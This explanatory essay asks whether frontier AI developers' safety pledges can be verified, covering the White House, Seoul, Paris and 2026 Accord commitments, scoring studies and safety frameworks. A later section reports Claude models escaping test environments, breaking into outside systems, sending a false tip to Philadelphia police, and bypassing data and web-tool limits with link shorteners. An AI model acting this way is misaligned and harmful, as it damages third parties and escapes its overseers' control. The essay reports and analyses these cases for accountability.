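# Can AI developers' safety commitments be verified, and should institutions or individual leaders be answerable for them?

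## What have AI developers promised, and how is a promise checked?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability when it is built. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build such models. Since 2023 these companies have promised governments, customers and the public that they will test the models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and hold them back if the risks are too high. Most of these promises are voluntary.

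AI developers' promises became harder to take on trust in 2026, when Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects these disclosures with the wording of a pledge that six companies signed that September. Outsiders therefore need a way to check whether a company kept its promises, and someone has to be answerable if it did not.

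A commitment is a developer's public or contractual statement that it will or will not do something. Verifying a commitment means establishing whether the developer has kept it, using evidence the developer does not fully control. A company's blog post saying that it tested a model is weak evidence because the company chose what to include.

### Four kinds of commitment

Commitments differ mostly in who can change them and who can enforce them. A joint pledge is a text that several companies sign, usually at a government's invitation. No signatory can easily change it alone, but it normally gives nobody a right to sue. A safety framework is a company's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company can usually change it.

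Contract terms bind a developer and a particular customer, and might limit what the customer does with a model or set a level of security. Either side can go to court over a breach, though outsiders often cannot read the contract. Charter provisions are part of the documents that set up a company. They can, for instance, give a board or a special class of owner the power to overrule management for the sake of a stated mission. A charter is harder to amend than a policy, but normally only a narrow group of people has legal standing to enforce it.

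The joint pledges are the natural starting point, because their texts are mostly public and the same words apply to every signatory.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. AGORA's archive of AI policy documents includes the text as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts; share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers; protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against hackers and insiders; and help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. They also agreed to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks; report publicly on what their systems can and cannot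 do; prioritise research on societal risks such as bias; and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

None of the eight commitments has a deadline, and some are much more specific than others. A company either brings in outside testers before a release or it doesn't, but it is much harder to say what evidence would show that a company had failed to prioritise research on societal risks.

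Eight more companies joined in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (Reuters, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*).

An early test of such promises followed the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, where four developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The delay doesn't establish that the companies broke their promise. But because the institute was supposed to receive the access, someone outside the companies could notice that it had not arrived.

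The next pledge was more exact. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the following summit in France. In that framework it would:

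- set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- lay down what it would do if a model reached one and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also agreed to assign staff and resources to the work, and to explain what role, if any, outsiders play in checking that they follow their own frameworks. The text includes a condition that promises be checkable: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

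The Seoul text still leaves companies considerable discretion. They may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. They may also withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company must set thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", but decides for itself where they lie. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai signed on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), days before the French summit at which the frameworks were due.

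### The White House Accord of September 2026

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. Outsiders therefore cannot check conduct against it. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump made public on his social network. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the title does not imply that the Accord covers only machines smarter than people.

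Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk also signed. Some reports of the signing call his company xAI, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* calls it SpaceXAI, and later coverage lists it as SpaceX.

The text itself fills one page, under the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its core is a set of four layers, most of whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Each company undertakes to provide:

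1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to ensure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
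3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Only the internal controls act on the models. Each layer above them checks the one below, which is a sensible design and familiar from finance. But the checks end with the company's own board. In Mascellino's summary of the layers, the auditor reports to the board committee, and there is no duty to publish the findings.

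The Accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump defended the Accord on the grounds that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to inspect. Congress was also at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier congressional report. In those circumstances a one-page deal gets something agreed quickly, and both Zuckerberg and Amodei described it as a start. White House adviser David Sacks read more into it, declaring that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for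 AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The main objection, made by Wheeler (2026) in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, is that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That seems a correct reading of the text, which contains no minimum standard for a control, a team or an audit.

The September text had no dates either. The dates came on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the schedule from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for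 those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) adds that the items due by 31 December include separate roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

Press accounts disagree about how firm the commitments are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, would follow a missed one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary. Without a stated repercussion, the deadlines seem binding only in the moral sense Trump gave the word.

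### Paris and Dumfries House

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. The official text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its verbs make some obligations stronger than others. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They support evaluation by independent experts only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management and of reporting lines that protect internal researchers, and they commit to "working on" a clear governance structure.

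Paris goes further than the Accord in one respect, because its signatories accept safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also recognised a need for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, but Paris sets no deadlines.

The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December 2026. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, which works on UK-US relations. According to LaCasse, there are ten principles. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control and protect the environment, with due regard for prudence, fairness and human dignity. It is unclear whether the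 principles bind anyone. They may do some good as statements of purpose, but it would be very hard to show that a company had failed to act with due prudence.

| Pledge | Companies that signed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability. July 2024: Apple | AGORA; White House; Reuters |
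| Seoul commitments | May 2024, from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI. May 2024, from elsewhere: Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai. February 2025: 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | AGORA; MLex |
| The Accord | September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Mascellino |
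| Paris Declaration | November 2026: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia (with the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) | Government of the Netherlands |
| Dumfries House Principles | December 2026: signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | LaCasse |

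Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris Declaration. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not sign the Declaration, so four of the six companies that promised to hire auditors have not joined its promise to build shutdown mechanisms. The United States government did not sign the Declaration either.

### What makes a promise checkable

A promise can be checked to the extent that it has five things: a named actor, a defined act, a date or trigger, evidence that someone else can see, and a consequence for breaking it. The consequence is arguably different from the other four, since a company can be shown to have broken a promise that carried no penalty. It belongs on the list because it gives someone a reason to check, and because finding a broken promise changes nothing without it.

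The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easy to check. The signatories are publicly listed, publication is a definite act, the deadline was the French summit, and anyone can see whether the document exists. The promise lacks only a consequence for breaking it. Seoul's most serious promise, to halt development if a company cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds, is much harder to check. It depends on the company's assessment of its own model, and the company may never release the evidence behind that assessment. The most important promises tend to be those for which the developer holds the evidence.

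Proof that a company did what it promised shows fairly little about safety. It leaves open whether the company did it well and whether anyone is safer as a result. A company might publish a safety framework on time, but with thresholds too vague to constrain anything. Or the thresholds might be excellent, and harm might come from a capability that nobody thought to test. A dated document can settle whether the company acted. Judging the quality of what it did takes expertise and usually inside access. Judging whether it made anyone safer requires a comparison with what the company would have done otherwise, which nobody observes, so the answers will mostly be arguments rather than findings.

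### A worked example: "hire an external auditor by 31 December"

This is among the most concrete items in any of the joint pledges, so it makes a fair test. Broken into yes-or-no questions, it looks like this:

| Question | Can an outsider answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has the company named an auditor by 31 December 2026? | Yes, by looking for an announcement |
| If it has named nobody, has it failed to hire one? | No. The reported schedule includes no duty to name the auditor, so silence proves nothing |
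| Is the auditor a separate organisation? | Yes, once the name is public |
| Is the auditor independent of the company? | Undecided. The Accord requires independence without defining it |
| Does an existing arrangement with an outside tester count as hiring? | Undecided |
| Does the audit cover every frontier model, including those in internal use? | Undecided |
| Will the auditor see non-public information? | Undecided |
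| Must the auditor finish by a set date? | Yes, and the answer is that no such date exists |
| Does a company that hires nobody face a stated penalty? | Yes, and the answer is that it does not |

In early January 2027, a journalist could fill in the rows about names for all six companies in an afternoon, if the companies chose to talk. The journalist could not fill in the rows about quality, because the wording leaves those questions open. The largest gap is the auditor's independence, which is also a problem in its own right because the company selects the auditor and presumably pays it.

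Two smaller ambiguities could make the promise meaningless. The first is that the Accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator". An evaluator may test what a model can do, while an auditor examines whether the company's controls work. The Accord gives both the same task, but a company that bought a round of model tests could claim with some plausibility to have complied. The second is the word "aim". In Stan's version of the schedule, it applies only to the board committee's meeting. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, an article on a small technology site, reports that the White House described all the measures as things the companies "will aim" to do. If that is correct, a company that tried and failed to find an auditor has kept its promise, and outsiders would have to verify what the company intended. Faisal also notes that the "critical areas"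 the new controls must cover are undefined.

Better drafting would close most of these gaps. Suppose each company had promised to publish, by 31 December, the name of an audit firm in which it holds no stake, the scope of the contract, and the date the firm will publish a summary of its findings. An outsider could then answer nearly every question about whether the company did what it promised, and could start to assess how well it did it. This would require no new technology or law, only that the six companies agree to more detailed wording.

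### Restraint beforehand, answerability afterwards

Verification shows whether a developer kept a promise, but not what should have held the developer to it or who should be held responsible for a breach. People often treat verification and accountability as the same question.

The question about restraint concerns the time before anything goes wrong. An institutional constraint is a limit that applies no matter who is in charge, such as a law, a board's power or an outside audit. The alternative is to rely on the judgement and character of the people at the top. They can act in situations that no rule foresaw, but they can also change their minds or leave. The Accord's second, third and fourth layers are institutional constraints, at least on paper, while the description "morally binding" appeals to character.

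Answerability concerns what happens after a failure. Under individual accountability, a named person must answer for the failure or can face punishment for it. Under entity liability, legal responsibility falls on the company and not on the people who run it. Although individuals signed the Accord, every duty in it belongs to a company. OpenAI's president signed it, rather than its chief executive, Sam Altman, and nothing in the four layers makes either man answerable if OpenAI fails to hire an auditor. Litigation has so far targeted the company too. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in which the plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defence.

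The two questions can have different answers. A developer might have a strong board and outside auditors while no executive risks a fine, or it might have a weak board and a chief executive who could go to prison. The questions are connected in one way, because a leader who expects to be punished for a breach has a reason to avoid one. But that deterrent works only if somebody is likely to discover the breach, and a leader who knows that outsiders cannot tell a real audit from a nominal one has much less to fear.

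## What can outsiders learn from published documents?

Most outsiders who want to check whether AI developers have broken their safety commitments have only what the companies publish, which means safety frameworks, blog posts, and the "model cards" or "system cards" in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran. These documents are free to read, and anyone can check a researcher's interpretation of them. The drawback is that the company wrote them. Several groups have used these documents to produce scores, which give a fair idea of how much an outsider can learn.

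### Sixteen companies and eight promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for published evidence that each of sixteen signatories is keeping the eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. The White House text was too loose to score directly because it does not specify how much of an activity is enough. The paper therefore divides the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to the original wording, with two to seven per commitment. The promise to prioritise research on societal risks has four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

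They then gathered what each company had released by 31 December 2024 by hand, and used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

Two members of the research team separately marked all 480 pairings of company and indicator. They gave a 1 where they found enough public evidence and a 0 where they did not, and recorded a source and a quotation to justify their marks. They agreed on 363 pairings, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people tossing coins would agree on about half, so this is respectable but not impressive. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

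Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in the published abstract and 53% in a longer version. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Forum members may take the promises more seriously, but most are also very large companies with the staff to write things down, and the scores can't be used to separate these explanations.

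Watermarking has the highest average of any single commitment, 92%, largely because companies that make no audio or images automatically received full marks. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%. Four of Anthropic's 24 points come from this rule, and without those four indicators its score would be 77%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. The longer version of the paper also contains a figure of 22.9%, because one table gives Palantir all three available points while the text lists it among the eleven with none. Counting Palantir as zero gives 17%, which also fits the paper's statement that no company got full marks. Some of the eleven largely don't develop their own models, so they had few weights to secure.

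### How a company earns a point

One of the three indicators on model weights concerns employees who might steal or leak a model. The White House text calls for a "robust insider threat detection program" matching the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. The indicator is a simpler test, which a company passes if its documents show that it runs such a programme for its models or AI services. A general statement about cybersecurity is not enough.

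The marks for Anthropic and Amazon came out as follows.

| Indicator | Anthropic | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps weights in a secure environment | 1. Describes controls aimed at protecting weights, including some that need two people to act together | 1. Describes how it secures weights on its cloud service |
| Detects insider threats | 1. Its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme | 0. The authors found nothing specific to its Nova models |
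| Limits access to staff who need it | 0. Describes tools for managing access, but not for weights specifically | 0. The authors found nothing |
| Score for the commitment | 67% | 33% |

Each point is also worth 3.3 percentage points of the company's overall score.

Anthropic's point for insider threats is based on a passage in its own policy, and nobody involved in the scoring saw whether the programme runs well or has ever caught anyone. Amazon's zero is equally weak evidence, since it would be surprising if one of the world's largest cloud companies had no means of spotting a dishonest employee. The scores accurately record what the two companies had written about insider threats, but they are close to useless as a measure of how well either one guards its models.

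Elsewhere the scoring was sometimes strict and sometimes generous. Adobe runs internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) on its image generator Firefly, but got no point because it didn't make clear which risks the exercise covers. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though, according to the paper, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The rule was to credit any constructive step and disregard contrary conduct. That keeps the scoring consistent, but it also means a company can score highly despite quite a lot of bad behaviour.

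### Is silence a failure?

One objection is that scores like these reward disclosure rather than good security. A company with excellent security gets a zero if its lawyers are too cautious to let it publish the details, while one with mediocre security can score well because its communications team describes it well. Withholding details may also be the responsible choice, since a full account of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them.

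Wang and colleagues concede that a company may be keeping a promise without publishing any evidence of it. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made the promises in public and have advocated transparency. The argument is stronger for the sixth commitment, on public reporting, because there the companies promised disclosure itself. But that commitment accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. On the other 23, a company could do everything it promised without telling anyone.

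The defence succeeds for those seven indicators, because they cover promises to publish, which a company breaks by staying silent. The average score on them was 64%. Every company described what its model can do, which also serves as advertising, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that covered severe risks. A few companies could argue that the promise did not yet apply to them, since the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Even so, this is the most damaging result in the study, more so than the 17% for model weights that its abstract highlights.

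For the remaining indicators, the authors also point out that at least one company published something on each of the three security indicators, which suggests that others could disclose more without endangering anything. That seems right, and it is a good reason to ask for more disclosure. But a zero for model weights means that the public has no evidence either way, so the commitment remains unverified rather than shown to be broken.

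Close reading is more useful when a company has made a claim about its own compliance. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies by releasing material about its models to everybody. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but didn't specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Researchers who assessed these claims rejected both without inside access. They recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did about each commitment.

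### Twelve safety frameworks

A joint pledge may be vague because many companies had to agree on it, but that doesn't excuse vagueness in a safety framework, which each company writes for itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. The researchers, working at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, used 65 weighted criteria to assess how closely each framework follows the practices of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score, their reasoning, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion.

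The criteria fall into four dimensions. The last column of the table shows the "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion.

| Dimension | What a good framework would contain | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet | 16% | 47% |
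| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it will accept, and which measurements show that it is near the limit | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Which safeguards it will use, chosen in advance and checked over time | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks the decision, and what the public hears | 20% | 75% |

Overall, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. These very low scores are measured against a standard from industries with decades of practice, and one of the study's authors had helped write the version it used. The peer ceiling is a fairer comparison because it includes only elements that at least one AI company has already put in writing. It is 54% overall, three times the median.

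Immature science therefore can't explain the whole shortfall. It is an especially poor excuse for weak governance, because companies could copy arrangements that banks have had for years. Most of the twelve scored zero on whether they have an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic, which scored 75%, was the only one to document something like a chief risk officer in detail.

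The study's most important finding for verification is about how commitments are worded. It favours a scheme in which a company sets two measurable thresholds, one for how dangerous a model is and one for how strong its safeguards are. If tests show that a model has reached the first, its safeguards must reach the second, and if they can't, the company pauses. An outsider with the test results could check whether the company had done as it said.

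Most of the actual frameworks are too vague for outsiders to check. Companies write that they "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". They describe thresholds with words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and all twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Companies also promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them, and often don't state who makes the final decision.

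A hypothetical company's framework says it will pause "as appropriate" if risks become severe. Its next model turns out to be alarmingly good at designing pathogens, and the company carries on without pausing. It can say that the risk was not severe or that a pause was not appropriate, and the wording is consistent with either answer. Even an investigator with every company document could not determine whether the company broke its promise, because the promise is too vague to rule out any course of action. Vague wording is therefore an obstacle to verification separate from secrecy.

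Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. Their commitments therefore depend on what other companies do, and the industry could lower its standards together without any company breaking its published commitments.

Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be sensible while the science is so uncertain, and they conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. They also warn that they assessed only what the documents contain, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse. Some revisions had weakened commitments, and without a log of changes and the reasons for them, a reader can't easily tell whether a company was making a sensible update or backing away from its commitments.

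### Grades from a panel of experts

Checking documents against a checklist does not show whether a company is doing enough. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tries to judge this in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to the harms that AI products already cause.

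The institute compiled evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a questionnaire it sent to the companies. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in each domain from A to F, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Four of the nine companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

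| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- |
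| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | D- |

The numbers in brackets are on the American grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0 and an A+ is 4.3. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", the domain that includes a company's strategy for the most extreme risks.

The finding that attracted most attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts. Unlike the grades, this finding doesn't depend much on trusting the panel, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Over roughly the same period, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they would support a pause in frontier development, but the institute points out that every such statement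 depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time.

The grades themselves deserve more caution, because nobody outside the institute can work out why a company got a C and not a C+, whereas a reader can retrace each of the 480 marks that Wang and colleagues awarded. Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Two of the indicators measure whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and neither has much to do with keeping promises.

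Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers fine-tune the models and add their own safety controls. The objection has some merit for indicators about safeguards that only a company hosting its own model can run. It is a weak answer to the reviewers' complaint that Mistral had not published a full safety framework, because a company can write one whether or not it releases its weights.

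### Why the same company gets different marks

OpenAI got the highest score in the White House study, 83%, and a C in the Index. Anthropic got 80% in the White House study, a C+ in the Index, and 34% for its safety framework from Stelling and colleagues. These results don't contradict each other, because the assessors asked different questions.

Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had published adequate evidence of doing what it promised. They deliberately set a low standard for vague promises, so a developer that writes a lot about its work will meet the standard for many of them. The Index's reviewers asked whether a company's conduct is good enough in absolute terms, given how dangerous they think the technology is. By their standard, a company can publish every test it runs and still deserve a C because the tests are too few or the plan for acting on them is poor. The White House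 study's evidence also ends seventeen months before the Index's, and in that time the models became far more capable and the companies loosened some of their policies.

Safety frameworks allow the clearest comparison, because the Index divides that domain into the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues use, from risk identification to risk governance. Anthropic gets a B- from the Index and 34% from Stelling and colleagues. It revised its framework between the two assessments, which may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the different standards applied. A B- presumably means that the document is decent for an AI company in 2026, while 34% means that it falls far short of what a nuclear operator would have.

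The companies' rankings vary less between assessments than their scores do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take the top three places in both the White House study and the Index, with Meta some way behind. So outsiders can probably learn more about these three than about most of their rivals. It is harder to say whether the three are also safer, because all these methods favour companies that publish a great deal.

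### Testing a promise by using it

Outsiders can check some promises more directly. The companies that signed the White House commitments had agreed to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses in their models, through bounties, contests or prizes. Several had made similar promises to the British government, which wanted clear and user-friendly ways to report a model's vulnerabilities. In February 2024 a researcher working in a personal capacity looked up how each company received such reports, sent test reports, and scored the results out of 20.

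Google and Nvidia got full marks. Microsoft scored 18, Anthropic 13, OpenAI 12, Amazon 6 and Stability AI 1. A company could have earned 17 points, enough for the top five, by listing an email address and replying to messages sent there. This would not have been hard, since the researcher found every company's press contact within minutes.

The researcher's ranking is almost the reverse of the one in the White House study, where Wang and colleagues gave Nvidia 0% for third-party reporting and OpenAI 100%. The two checks were ten months apart, and OpenAI may have improved. But the main reason is that Wang and colleagues looked for a published bounty scheme covering the company's AI, while the researcher looked for a working way to report a flaw. Nvidia had no scheme that satisfied Wang and colleagues, but it had an exceptionally clear contact point, which someone who had just found a dangerous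 flaw would probably prefer.

A test like this gives better evidence than a document because the company doesn't choose the question and has less chance to prepare the answer. But outsiders can test few promises this way. They can't lawfully try to steal a model's weights to see whether the company detects the attempt, and they can't watch what a company does when a model crosses a threshold. The 2024 scores are nearly three years old and come from one person's trial, so they are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to these companies today.

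### When companies report on themselves

Outsiders depend largely on developers to tell them what happens inside the developers' own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, illustrates both the value and the limits of such reports. It describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies.

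Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case involving the police in Philadelphia. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing a task that required it to invent and perform example actions on randomly selected web pages. It reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police first learned of this when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They checked their records and found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached an officer.

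The warning came 81 days after the false tip. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). During those 81 days, only Anthropic's staff and the police could have told the public. The staff first had to discover what the model had done, and the police had the evidence in their files but no reason to look at it.

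The October report also does not name the organisations involved, and it gives less detail than Anthropic otherwise would have. Anthropic explained that the organisations had asked not to be named and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are respectable reasons, but readers must therefore take the company's word that the cases it had found "to date" had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police, who spoke of real victims and grieving families, seem to have judged the impact differently.

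What outsiders can learn is limited even more by what a company detects than by what it discloses, because it can't report what it hasn't found. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of test runs, but the search missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff came across the missing set while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and the company reported no further cases of similar severity.

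A model broke into outside systems in January, and its developer, Anthropic, discovered this about seven months later, partly because an outside investigator had asked for the files. Until then, even an honest and complete account of what Anthropic knew would have omitted the incident.

The company's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The July explanation was more comfortable for a company that sells the models. Anyone who read only the July report would have had a mistaken idea of what went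 wrong.

Self-published reports still have some value. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident, so its admissions are more believable than its reassurances. Anthropic also publicly corrected its own account when it could have let the first one stand. But comparing companies by the number of incidents they report can mislead readers. In September, for example, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune. Such a count depends partly on how much a developer searches. One that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will have more incidents to report than one that searches none, which can truthfully say it found nothing.

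## Do commitments hold if the company can rewrite them?

Anyone who compares a company's conduct with its safety framework needs the framework to stay the same for a while. But companies amend their own frameworks, sometimes several times a year. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version, 3.4, as current.

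Most of the amendments are minor, and a few make the policy stricter. The most important one concerns what Anthropic will do if a model becomes dangerous before its protections are ready.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The policy began as if-then rules. If a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to ordinary models and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones.

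When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government more directly of a "commitment to pause the scaling" of its models, delay their deployment, or both. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) specified that if a model in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".
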